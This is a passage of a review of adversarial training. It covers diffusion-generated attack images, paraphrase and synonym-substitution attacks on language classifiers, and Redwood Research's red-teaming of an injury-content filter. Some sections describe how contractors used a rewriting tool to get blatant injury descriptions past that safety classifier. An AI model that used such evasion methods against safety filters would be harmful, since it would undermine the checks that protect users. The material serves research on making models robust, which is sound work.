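Here g(y, c_w) is the distribution of pictures that Stable Diffusion generates for the label y and the prompt. The objective is an average over pictures, so not every picture has to fool f.

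Yeo and colleagues generate images whose labels don't depend on the prompt. For animal pictures, they cut the animal out of a real photograph, use Stable Diffusion to generate new surroundings, and paste the original animal back in. For depth estimation, where a model predicts the distance to every point in a room, they use an add-on called ControlNet to make the picture follow a given depth map.

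Yeo and colleagues compare these adversarial prompts with plain ones, such as "nature". They also test guided adversarial prompts, which use CLIP to steer the images towards the conditions the model will face. This guidance needs either a description of those conditions or a few dozen unlabelled photographs.

iWildCam is a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The task was to recognise six kinds of animal and empty scenes. Yeo and colleagues added 2,224 generated pictures (27 per cent of the resulting training set) to 6,000 real ones. They tested on two camera locations absent from the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

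| Source of the generated pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 72.94% | 73.07% |
| Guided prompts made against the ResNet-50 | 83.97% | 72.61% |
| Guided prompts made against the ViT | 83.87% | 77.21% |

Guided adversarial prompts beat plain ones by 11.0 points for the ResNet-50 and 4.1 for the ViT. Yeo and colleagues conclude that pictures made against one network can still significantly improve another, but only the ResNet-50 benefited this way. The ViT did slightly worse with pictures made against the ResNet-50 than with plain ones. The ResNet-50 did almost equally well with guided pictures made against either network, so its large gain hardly depends on the pictures targeting its own mistakes. Much of that gain may come from the guidance, which used photographs from the test locations.

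Unguided adversarial prompts are a fairer test of the search because they use no information about the test locations. On iWildCam they also beat plain prompts. With few generated pictures, they beat ALIA, an earlier method by Dunlap and colleagues in which a language model writes prompts from captions of target photographs. Cutting the number of pictures to 556 lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 per cent with adversarial prompts, guided or not, and by 9 per cent with ALIA's. The training also differed between the two methods. ALIA's pictures worked best when the network trained on the task from the beginning, while the adversarial ones worked best when only the last layer of an already trained network changed.

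The result was different on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which every training picture shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, while the test set contains all four combinations. Yeo and colleagues added up to 839 generated pictures to the 1,139 originals, so that generated pictures made up as much as 42 per cent of the total. Unguided adversarial prompts did about as well as plain ones when few pictures were added, and worse when more were added. Guided prompts did best with few added pictures, because they mostly produced the combinations missing from the training set, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

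For both animal tasks Yeo and colleagues report accuracy only under the changed conditions, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### Clean and shifted error in depth estimation

The depth experiment does measure performance on ordinary pictures. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned a U-Net, a standard network for tasks that need an output for every pixel, on 80,000 generated pictures of rooms. The table gives the network's average error multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Common corruptions include blur, noise and fog, while 3D corruptions account for the room's shape. Replica is a separate set of indoor scenes.

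| Extra training pictures | Clean | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 | 5.38 |
| Plain prompt ("room") | 2.47 | 5.03 | 4.17 | 5.30 |
| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Adversarial prompts, starting from the photograph | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 4.96 |
| Style augmentation, no diffusion model | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 5.16 |

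Random prompts are the best control because they also consist of invented words but involve no search. They didn't help on common corruptions, so all of the improvement there, from 4.93 to 4.36, comes from the adversarial search. On 3D corruptions and Replica, random prompts produced about nine tenths of the gain that adversarial prompts did, so the search added little.

The diffusion method with the lowest errors starts denoising from a noisy copy of the original photograph instead of pure noise, which keeps the generated image closer to the photograph. There is no matching control with random prompts, so the method's extra gain may come from this closeness rather than from the search.

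Every kind of generated picture raised clean error. Adversarial prompts raised it by 6 per cent, or by 10 per cent when they started from the photograph. Random prompts raised it by about 1 per cent and the plain "room" prompt by 5 per cent, so generated pictures can harm clean performance even without an adversarial search.

Style augmentation, which repaints training photographs in other styles without a diffusion model, did slightly better than the best diffusion method on both kinds of corruption and raised error on clean images much less. It did worse only on Replica. With a second depth model, a transformer, its lead on common corruptions was wider, with an error of 2.80 against 3.35. Yeo and colleagues call the approaches comparable, but style augmentation looks like the better choice for this task because it takes far less computation.

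Repeating the loop of searching, generating and retraining didn't help either. Eight rounds gave about the same final error as a single round with the same total number of prompts and pictures. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and in later rounds Yeo and colleagues had trouble finding new adversarial prompts unless they let the search use more invented words.

### Ordinary generated images in norm-bounded training

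Diffusion models also supply images for norm-bounded adversarial training. Each generated image takes the place of a real photograph, and PGD then adds the small change that makes it an attack.

In 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues reported in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that a newer diffusion model made generated training images more effective. Using generated images but no outside datasets, they reached a robust accuracy of 70.69 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous best. On CIFAR-100 they reached 42.67 per cent.

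These gains were measured with attacks that stay inside a norm limit in both training and testing, so they are not evidence for unrestricted adversarial training. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Chen and colleagues attacked with AdvDiffuser had already been trained on diffusion images in this way. It was among the most robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and they report success rates close to 100 per cent against the top models there. Training on more images makes a classifier harder to fool with small changes, but evidently gives it little protection against the images AdvDiffuser generates.

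### Cost per image

Searching separately for each picture takes a lot of time and memory. Lin and colleagues needed about a minute and 22 gigabytes of graphics memory for one picture of 128 by 128 pixels. At that rate, one graphics processor would take about 2.4 years to produce a set as large as ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, even if every search succeeded. AdvDiffuser took 12.8 seconds per face, about half the time of the AC-GAN attack. ScoreAdv runs 3,000 denoising steps per picture, in three rounds of 1,000. Newer diffusion models that need only one to four steps would reduce this computation considerably.

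Yeo and colleagues avoid most of the computation by reusing prompts. Each search took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and 32 prompts supplied all 80,000 pictures for the U-Net. The search therefore took about 0.7 seconds per picture, not counting the time to generate it. However, about 2,500 pictures share each prompt, and they tend to have the same style.

### Drifting labels and learnable artefacts

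An adversarial search can raise the classifier's loss by making the label wrong. In the iWildCam experiment, Yeo and colleagues at first rewarded any drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct animal. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew an elephant next to a giraffe, so the label "giraffe" no longer described the whole picture. The researchers then rewarded uncertainty across all the classes instead, which removes the reward for adding a recognisable animal.

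In the depth experiment, long searches produced rooms that no longer matched their depth maps, so Yeo and colleagues stopped each search once the U-Net's loss reached 0.08, about 3.4 times its ordinary error. This protects the labels but also limits how difficult the training images can be, much as GAT's ten-step limit does. For segmentation, they found that ControlNet didn't follow its label maps accurately enough to be useful.

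Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to a diffusion model's latent code can change what the picture shows. When they searched for images that would both fool the classifier and stay close to a given photograph, the results tended to lose the likeness. They now handle the two goals separately, first adapting the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph reliably and then starting the attack.

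The attack does not always cause the drift. Among Lin and colleagues' broccoli pictures, 8 per cent looked unnatural before the search began and 6 per cent during it. These rates come from one class that had passed their screening, so the rates may be higher for harder classes.

Generated images with correct labels can still mislead a classifier if their style hints at the label. This may have happened on Waterbirds, where Yeo and colleagues used four adversarial prompts for waterbirds and four others for landbirds. If each prompt has its own style, a network can learn to recognise the style instead of the bird, which doesn't help it classify real photographs. On iWildCam, where unguided adversarial prompts did help, all the classes shared the same four prompts, so style gave no clue to the animal. Yeo and colleagues suggest instead that the Waterbirds result was poor because the pictures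 looked too unlike the test set. Repeating the experiment with the same prompts for both kinds of bird would help distinguish the two explanations.

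## Automatic paraphrase and word substitution

An attacker can change every pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to see. Ivgi and Berant (2021) point out in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* that text has no equivalent, because it consists of separate words and readers notice any change to them. Counting the changed words can't replace the norm used to limit changes to an image, since adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning with one word, while a full paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning.

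Language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and some methods train on small, norm-bounded changes to them. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real word, so nobody could type such an attack. Methods that produce readable text need a way to preserve meaning, such as a paraphrasing network, a set of replacement rules or a list of synonyms.

### Rewriting a sentence to a template

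*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. The user describes the structure with a template, which is the top two levels of a parse tree. For example, "She drove home" has the template S → NP VP, meaning a sentence made of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.

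SCPN learned from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences. One sentence in each pair came from a collection of Czech-English translations, and the other was a machine translation of its Czech version into English. A parser labelled the structure of each sentence, and SCPN learned to produce one sentence in a pair from the other sentence and the desired structure.

To rewrite the film-review sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", it works as follows:

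1. Choose a template, here a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
2. Expand the template into a full parse tree with a separate network.
3. Write a sentence with that structure: "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".
4. Discard the result if it shares too few words and phrases with the original, or if a similarity model gives it a low score.

A sentiment classifier labelled the original sentence correctly and the rewritten one incorrectly.

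Iyyer and colleagues tested SCPN on two tasks. In SST, a classifier labels a film-review sentence as positive or negative, and in SICK, it identifies how two short sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other. They rewrote each test sentence with ten templates. A prediction counted as broken if the classifier was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. They then paraphrased the training sentences with the same templates, added the paraphrases to the training data, and retrained the classifiers. For comparison, they did the same with plain back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back with no control over its structure.

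| Task and paraphraser | Clean: before | Clean: after | Broken: before | Broken: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, SCPN | 83.1% | 83.0% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| SST, back-translation | 83.1% | 82.3% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| SICK, SCPN | 82.1% | 82.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| SICK, back-translation | 82.1% | 82.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases cut broken predictions by a quarter on SST and by two fifths on SICK, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Back-translation lowered SST accuracy by 0.8 points and barely improved robustness, probably because its paraphrases tend to keep the original sentence structure.

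Each row uses the same paraphraser for training and testing, so the results show resistance only to templates used in training, as Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge. The training set also included paraphrases whether or not they fooled the classifier, so the method is plain data augmentation, with adversarial selection only in the test.

### Two successors that lowered clean accuracy

SCPN needs paraphrase pairs for training. *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs* (Huang and Chang, 2021) introduced SynPG, a model that does not need them. One part of SynPG encodes a sentence's words without their order, another encodes its parse tree, and a third learns to rebuild the sentence from both encodings. Given a different parse tree, the trained model produces a paraphrase.

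This design can confuse who did what, because it discards word order. When asked for a passive version of "The dog chased the cat on the street", SynPG produced "The dog was chased by the cat on the street". *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with AMRPG, which replaces the unordered words with a graph of the sentence's meaning that records who did what to whom.

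Both papers report adding four paraphrases of every training example and then attacking the trained classifiers with SCPN. SST-2 is a sentiment task based on SST. The task in MRPC is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Paper and task | Clean: original data | Clean: with SynPG | Clean: with AMRPG | Broken: original data | Broken: with SynPG | Broken: with AMRPG |
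|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, SST-2 | 91.9% | 88.9% | – | 46.7% | 39.6% | – |
| 2021, MRPC | 84.1% | 80.1% | – | 52.8% | 35.5% | – |
| 2021, RTE | 63.2% | 60.7% | – | 58.3% | 33.9% | – |
| 2022, SST-2 | 92.2% | 91.5% | 91.6% | 38.8% | 38.5% | 36.7% |
| 2022, MRPC | 83.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 52.9% | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| 2022, RTE | 62.1% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 40.3% | 39.3% |

Clean accuracy fell in every comparison. SynPG lowered it by 2.5 to 4.0 points in 2021, but by 0.4 to 2.7 points in the 2022 rerun. One likely reason is that the 2022 experiment gave each original example four times the weight of a paraphrase, so the two groups counted equally overall. Huang and Chang describe simply adding the paraphrases, which would make up 80 per cent of the training data if every example had equal weight. The gains in robustness also shrank. On SST-2, SynPG reduced broken predictions by 7.1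 points in 2021 but by only 0.3 points in 2022.

Poor paraphrases could explain some of the drop in performance. Paid workers judged that 23.7 per cent of SynPG's outputs were not paraphrases at all, and that only 44.3 per cent were both faithful and grammatical. In a similar test, the figures for SCPN were 18.3 and 62.3 per cent. Swapping the subject and object rarely changes the sentiment of a review, but it can easily make an MRPC or RTE label wrong.

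However, AMRPG, which was designed to avoid these errors, did no better than SynPG on clean data. It scored the same on MRPC, 0.1 points higher on SST-2 and 2.9 points lower on RTE. The templates may be part of the reason. In 2022 Huang and colleagues used the same four templates for every example, including one for a bare noun phrase and one for a sentence fragment. Iyyer and colleagues had warned that long sentences may not fit into a noun phrase.

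### Swapping subject and object on purpose

A sentence with its subject and object swapped is useful for training if its label changes too. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used such sentences to correct a known fault in BERT, a widely used language model. After training on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, BERT tended to classify one sentence as following from another whenever they shared the same words. For example, it would classify "the actor saw the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer saw the actor".

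Min and colleagues took sentences such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", swapped the subject and object, and labelled the result as not following from the original. They added 101 to 1,215 such pairs to a training set of 297,000, without checking whether BERT got each pair wrong, so this is ordinary data augmentation. The new sentences are also not paraphrases, because the swap deliberately changes the meaning.

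With the largest set, accuracy on test pairs designed to expose the fault rose from 28 to 73 per cent, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. Accuracy also improved on structures absent from the added data, rising from 33 to 83 per cent on relative clauses, for example. But BERT became less accurate on pairs where shared words did point to the right answer, and it still failed on most passive sentences.

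Some of the new labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. The errors did not measurably reduce MNLI accuracy, perhaps because the additions made up at most 0.4 per cent of the training data. The experiment needed no automatic search because researchers had already found the weakness and knew which examples would target it.

### Finding rules that fool a model

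Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, automated the search for such weaknesses. They begin by translating a sentence x into French and Portuguese and back to obtain possible paraphrases. Each paraphrase x′ receives the score

$$S(x,x')=\min\Big(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\Big)$$

where P(x′|x) is the probability that the translation models turn x into x′. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability among them. A paraphrase is an adversarial example if its score is above a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set with the help of human ratings, and the model's answer changes.

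The method then turns individual examples into general rules. If "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" and the answer changes, the candidate rules include What → Which and What NOUN → Which NOUN. The method discards the first rule, which also produces "Which is he doing?", because at least 90 per cent of a rule's outputs must keep their meaning. A greedy procedure then repeatedly picks the remaining rule that adds the most new errors, and people check the final list. What NOUN → Which NOUN changed 3.9 per cent of the correct answers of a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2 per cent of a sentiment model's correct answers.

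To test retraining, Ribeiro and colleagues applied 4 rules to the picture questions and 16 to the sentiment data, and added the altered examples to the training sets. They then applied the same rules to validation examples that the model had answered correctly. Errors on the altered validation examples fell from 12.6 to 1.4 per cent for picture questions, and from 12.6 to 3.4 per cent for sentiment. Error on unaltered examples rose from 44.4 to 45.7 per cent for picture questions and fell from 22.1 to 21.3 per cent for sentiment. Neither change was larger than those from retraining with a different random seed.

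The adversarial search for rules happens only once, against the original model. The low error rates afterwards show that retraining fixed the faults it targeted, but not whether a new search would find others.

### Searching through synonyms

Word substitution keeps the structure of a text and replaces some of its words. The number of possible versions grows very quickly. If each of N words has M synonyms, there are (M + 1)ᴺ − 1 altered texts, so ten words with three synonyms each give more than a million. Attacks therefore usually take a greedy route:

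1. Rank the words by their influence on the model's prediction.
2. Try the synonyms of the most influential word.
3. Discard any that change the part of speech or make the whole text too different in meaning, according to a similarity model.
4. Keep the synonym that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label.
5. Stop if the model is now wrong. Otherwise move to the next word.

A well-known attack of this kind, TextFooler, ranks words by deleting each in turn and running the model again, which can take hundreds of runs for a long review. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the search cheap enough for repeated training with a method called A2T. It measures the importance of word i from the gradient of the loss:

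$$I(x_i)=\|\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\|_1$$

Here e_i is the word's embedding, and the double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. One forward and backward pass through the model is enough to rank every word. A2T also uses a smaller similarity model. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

A2T first trains the model for one pass on the ordinary data. Before each of three further passes, it attacks the current model until the successful examples equal 20 per cent of the training set, then trains on both these and the originals. Unlike the paraphrase methods, it skips any text for which the attack fails, so every added example has fooled the model.

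Yoo and Qi also tested a variant, A2T-MLM, in which BERT suggests the replacement words. A2T normally takes them from word embeddings adjusted to place synonyms close together. BERT suggests words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning, so it may suggest "terrible" as a replacement for "wonderful". The table gives BERT's accuracy on ordinary test data and on a different collection. IMDB, MR and Yelp are sets of reviews, and SNLI, like MNLI, consists of sentence pairs.

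| Trained on → other collection | Clean: ordinary | Clean: A2T | Clean: A2T-MLM | Other: ordinary | Other: A2T | Other: A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Yelp | 93.97% | 94.49% | 93.05% | 92.13% | 92.50% | 90.67% |
| MR → Yelp | 85.40% | 85.61% | 83.80% | 90.60% | 88.45% | 85.32% |
| Yelp → IMDB | 96.34% | 96.68% | 95.85% | 88.31% | 89.24% | 85.01% |
| SNLI → MNLI | 90.29% | 90.16% | 87.87% | 73.34% | 73.79% | 70.93% |

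The results were similar with RoBERTa, a related language model. Across the two models, A2T improved clean accuracy in six of eight cases and accuracy on the other collection in six of eight. The gains in clean accuracy were only 0.2 to 0.5 points, or two to five more correct answers on MR's roughly 1,000 test reviews. A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

For BERT on IMDB, A2T reduced the success rate of its own attack from 42.9 to 12.7 per cent. It protected less well against TextFooler, and the effect varied by dataset. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 66.0 per cent on IMDB but only from 91.6 to 90.6 per cent on MR, and it rose slightly on Yelp.

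### Offline and online generation

Ivgi and Berant studied when to generate the adversarial examples. In offline generation, the attack runs once against a finished model, and a new model trains on the original data plus the resulting examples. In online generation, the attack runs at every training step against the current model, and adversarial texts make up half of each batch. Online generation can adapt to the model's changing weaknesses but needs far more computation. A2T falls between the two because it generates new examples before each pass through the data.

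Their attack allows synonym changes to at most 10 per cent of the words. Each new word must keep the part of speech, preserve the meaning according to a similarity model, and not make the text much less probable according to the language model GPT-2. Their best-first search, BFF, keeps a list of partly altered texts and always continues from the one on which the target model is least confident in the correct label. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to an earlier version when a promising change doesn't lead to a successful attack.

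The comparison includes offline random sampling, which adds altered texts without using the model to choose them, and online random sampling, which draws 1,000 altered texts and keeps the most harmful. FreeLB trains on norm-bounded changes to embeddings. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each figure is the average of three runs, and robust accuracy is measured against both BFF and TextFooler.

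| Training | Clean: SST-2 | Clean: IMDB | Clean: BoolQ | Robust: SST-2 | Robust: IMDB | Robust: BoolQ | Time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | ×1 |
| FreeLB | 92.5% | 93.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | ×1.8 |
| Random offline, 1 copy | 91.9% | 93.5% | 85.6% | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | ×1.5 |
| Random offline, 12 copies | 91.5% | 93.7% | 85.8% | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | ×11.5 |
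| BFF offline | 91.8% | 93.7% | 85.8% | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | ×60.0 |
| Random online | 91.7% | 94.1% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | ×249.3 |
| BFF online | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | ×270.7 |

Online BFF gave the best robust accuracy on all three tasks. On IMDB it reached 78.9 per cent, 24.6 points above offline BFF, and clean accuracy rose as well. But training took 271 times as long as ordinary training.

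Ivgi and Berant call the common practice of offline adversarial generation misguided, because training with twelve random copies does better than offline BFF on IMDB and BoolQ and takes about a fifth of the time. This is sound advice about computation, but offline BFF adds only one altered text per example, so a fair test of adversarial selection compares it with a single random copy. In that comparison, offline BFF does better on all three tasks, by 1.1, 4.0 and 10.1 points. Choosing harmful examples helps, but at this small scale, using more random examples can make up for not choosing them.

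These robustness figures come from attacks that use the same synonyms as the training, so they say little about other kinds of rewording.

FreeLB's changes are norm-bounded, yet it raised clean accuracy on all three tasks by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Adversarial training on text can therefore avoid losing clean accuracy without lifting the norm limit. This fits the remark by Mao and colleagues that adversarial training tends to help language models, and it weakens the suggestion by Ji and colleagues that unrestricted examples are what prevent the loss.

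### Why some studies found a cost

Of the factors that may affect clean accuracy, paraphrase quality has the best evidence. Training with A2T usually raised clean accuracy, while training with A2T-MLM always lowered it, although the two methods differ only in where their replacement words come from. Yoo and Qi attribute the difference to replacements that change a text's meaning and so make its label wrong. Iyyer and colleagues' results for back-translation fit the same pattern. It lowered accuracy on SST, where workers found the original label still correct for 68.1 per cent of its adversarial paraphrases, but hardly lowered it on SICK, where the figure was 81.0 per cent.

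The number of copies alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. Twelve random copies of every text did little harm in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, and Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates, while SynPG lowered accuracy with four copies. The difference may come from how far the copies depart from ordinary text. Ivgi and Berant changed at most a tenth of the words, whereas SynPG rebuilt whole sentences and often made them ungrammatical. Many copies probably do harm mainly when they are poor, because they then outweigh the good data. The 2022 rerun of SynPG supports this, since it gave the originals more weight and accuracy fell less.

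Dataset size is a weaker explanation. SST-2 is by far the largest of SynPG's three datasets, but accuracy fell more on it in 2021 than on RTE, the smallest. A2T slightly lowered accuracy on SNLI, which has 550,000 training examples, and slightly raised it on MR, which has 8,500. A small dataset may matter more for accuracy on other datasets, since BERT trained with A2T on MR lost 2.2 points on Yelp reviews.

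The starting model could also affect the results. Iyyer and colleagues used an older kind of network that scored 83.1 per cent on SST, whereas Huang and Chang's classifier already scored 91.9 per cent on SST-2. A weaker model has more to learn from additional sentences, even imperfect ones. No experiment here tests this directly by applying the same paraphrases to both kinds of model.

### Large language models as paraphrasers

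Large language models can write more fluent paraphrases than SCPN or SynPG, and they accept instructions about what to preserve. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses one to write training examples for a detector of harmful commands hidden in documents. The model receives the surrounding document and instructions to keep the attacker's goal, then writes three versions of each command in each of seven styles. Each version replaces only the original command, so the rest of the document stays harmless and the labels are easy to assign. The procedure discards duplicates and unreadable responses but keeps versions that the detector would already catch, and it generates all versions once, before training. This offline method is therefore closer to plain augmentation than to A2T.

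*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tests paraphrase training on detectors of machine-written text. Detectors trained only on unaltered text did much worse when a paraphraser rewrote the test passages. Detectors trained on passages rewritten once performed steadily at every level of rewriting in the test. A second round of rewriting, with the paraphrasing model DIPPER, added very little. One paraphrase per passage may therefore be enough when the expected attack is a paraphrase.

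The benefit is less reliable when the attacks take other forms. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score texts, including rerankers, which order search results. Paraphrase training produced weak and inconsistent gains, and made rerankers less robust to some attacks that alter individual words or characters. The researchers left it out of their final combination of training methods.

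## Adversarial text written by people

Paraphrasing networks and synonym searches can make only the kinds of change their designers built in. A person can also invent a new situation, hint at something instead of stating it, or rely on a fact the model doesn't know. To collect adversarial text from people, researchers ask a writer to type an input, look at the model's immediate answer and revise the input until the model gets it wrong. They then follow the usual loop of checking labels, retraining and attacking again. Developers of chat models call a similar procedure red-teaming.

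In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) made early use of this loop to train detectors of offensive messages. Writers trying to get past a detector swore less than the people in existing datasets. They gave offence through figurative language, negation and allusions that require knowledge of the world. Detectors trained on these messages were harder to fool.

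### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the more demanding goal of building a model that never makes a certain kind of mistake, as practice for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. In their task, a text generator trained on fan fiction reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to any character. A classifier scores each candidate sentence for injury, and the system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold and generates another.

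The first classifier learned from 166,210 snippets, each made of three story sentences and a continuation. Contractors had labelled about 10 per cent of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed:

1. **Manual writing.** Contractors wrote or edited snippets by hand until the score fell below 5 per cent, which produced 1,492 training snippets.
2. **Paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 rewrote the successful snippets with new names and details but the same events. Ziegler and colleagues kept only the versions that the classifier still passed as harmless, and had people label all 12,514 of them.
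3. **Tool-assisted rewriting.** Contractors edited snippets in an interface that highlighted the most influential words. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This round produced 4,904 snippets.

One recorded attack with the tool started from a sentence that scored 67 per cent, about searching a building that held over a hundred bodies. After 22 minutes of suggested replacements and small manual edits, the sentence scored below 0.3 per cent, although it now mentioned a hundred "mummified rotting bodies".

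Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary snippet for every new one they added, keeping every training set at 166,210 snippets, so a larger training set can't explain any gain. By the end, 11 per cent of the snippets were new. Labellers judged only about a third of these injurious, so the classifier had been right to accept most of them.

The design has no comparison group of contractors who wrote stories without trying to fool the classifier. Some of the benefit could therefore come from human-written text, or from the high share of injuries in it, rather than from adversarial selection.

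### Time needed to find a failure

Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors took to find a new failure. The table gives the average time in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both conditions. The tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. An earlier draft of the paper put the speedup at a factor of ten, based on an informal trial with one contractor.

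The interface accepts only snippets that fool the classifier, so each classifier misses every example written against it. As Ziegler and colleagues added rounds of training, their classifiers missed a steadily smaller share of the injuries in examples written against the other classifiers. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. In one snippet that fooled the final classifier, a character only implies the injury by remarking that someone made it look easy yesterday.

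These tests used the same kind of attack as the last round of training, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that they had no satisfactory way to measure robustness to arbitrary attacks. Serious failures were also still possible. Using the tool, one researcher took about an hour to write a passage describing a man whose heart explodes, killing him instantly, and the classifier passed it as harmless.

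### Did ordinary performance stay the same?

The claim that adversarial training worked "without affecting in-distribution performance" is based on a test set of about 100,000 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them injurious. The last column of the table estimates how often the generator and filter together would still output injurious text.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected | Failures per 100,000 outputs |
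|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With manual examples | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases too | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites too | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

The first classifier missed so few injuries that the test could detect only a very large change. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.3 per cent. The difference would not have been statistically significant if the final classifier had missed six injuries, three times as many, or none. The intervals for the last column all run from zero to between 5.6 and 10 failures per 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues think even these are probably too narrow.

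Doubtful labels make such small counts even harder to interpret. One of the final classifier's two misses was a remark that Logan "didn't look so good" when last seen, which could mean he was hurt or drunk. The labellers had no "unsure" option for this test set because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them.

False alarms are much easier to measure, since there were about 97,600 harmless snippets. The final classifier rejected slightly fewer of them than the first, while the two intermediate classifiers rejected 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points more. But each classifier had its own threshold, between 0.17 and 0.21 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues had set each one as low as they could while human raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. Raters preferred the filtered stories 49 to 50 per cent of the time for every classifier, which confirms that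 the thresholds were set as intended but is little evidence of the effect of adversarial training.

A comparison across 20 thresholds between 0.01 and 10 per cent gives better support. Every classifier misses more injuries at the higher thresholds, which makes differences easier to see. Even there, the adversarially trained classifiers did not look noticeably worse. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large drop in performance on ordinary stories, though it can't rule out a modest one, and it found no improvement.

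The low thresholds may also have hidden a drawback that would matter elsewhere. Rejecting a quarter of harmless snippets was acceptable here because the generator could always write another sentence. Ziegler and colleagues warn that so many false rejections may not be acceptable in other important tasks.

### Redwood's reassessment

In September 2022 Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the team's first blog post had been too positive in tone and that the team regretted the misleading impression it gave. They had hoped for a filter with no detectable failures, but random sampling still found some. A colleague had also used the tool to write another blatant example, in which a character's eyes explode. The example took about 40 minutes to write and scored 0.10 per cent, below even the strict threshold.

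A follow-up analysis found that the classifier had learned little from the last round. At a threshold of 50 per cent, it labelled more than 99 per cent of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most were injurious. It therefore caught such rewrites at the working threshold only because it gave them slightly raised, but still very low, scores. The post attributes this to the small size of the model, which had 304 million parameters and only about 6,000 adversarial examples to learn from.

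dmz also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up telltale signs of the contractors' style, which would make it warier of their snippets without making it better at recognising injuries. The team had updated the target model only once during the last round, so contractors could repeat a simple trick many times. More frequent retraining might have blocked each trick and pushed them towards new ones. The contractors also had no reason to write blatant injuries, because a borderline case earned the same credit and was easier to get past the classifier.

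The post does not treat the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since different choices might have given better results. It also recommends a different kind of task, because the injury filter could fail by not understanding a sentence, and a larger model would do better for reasons unrelated to the training method.

### A randomised comparison

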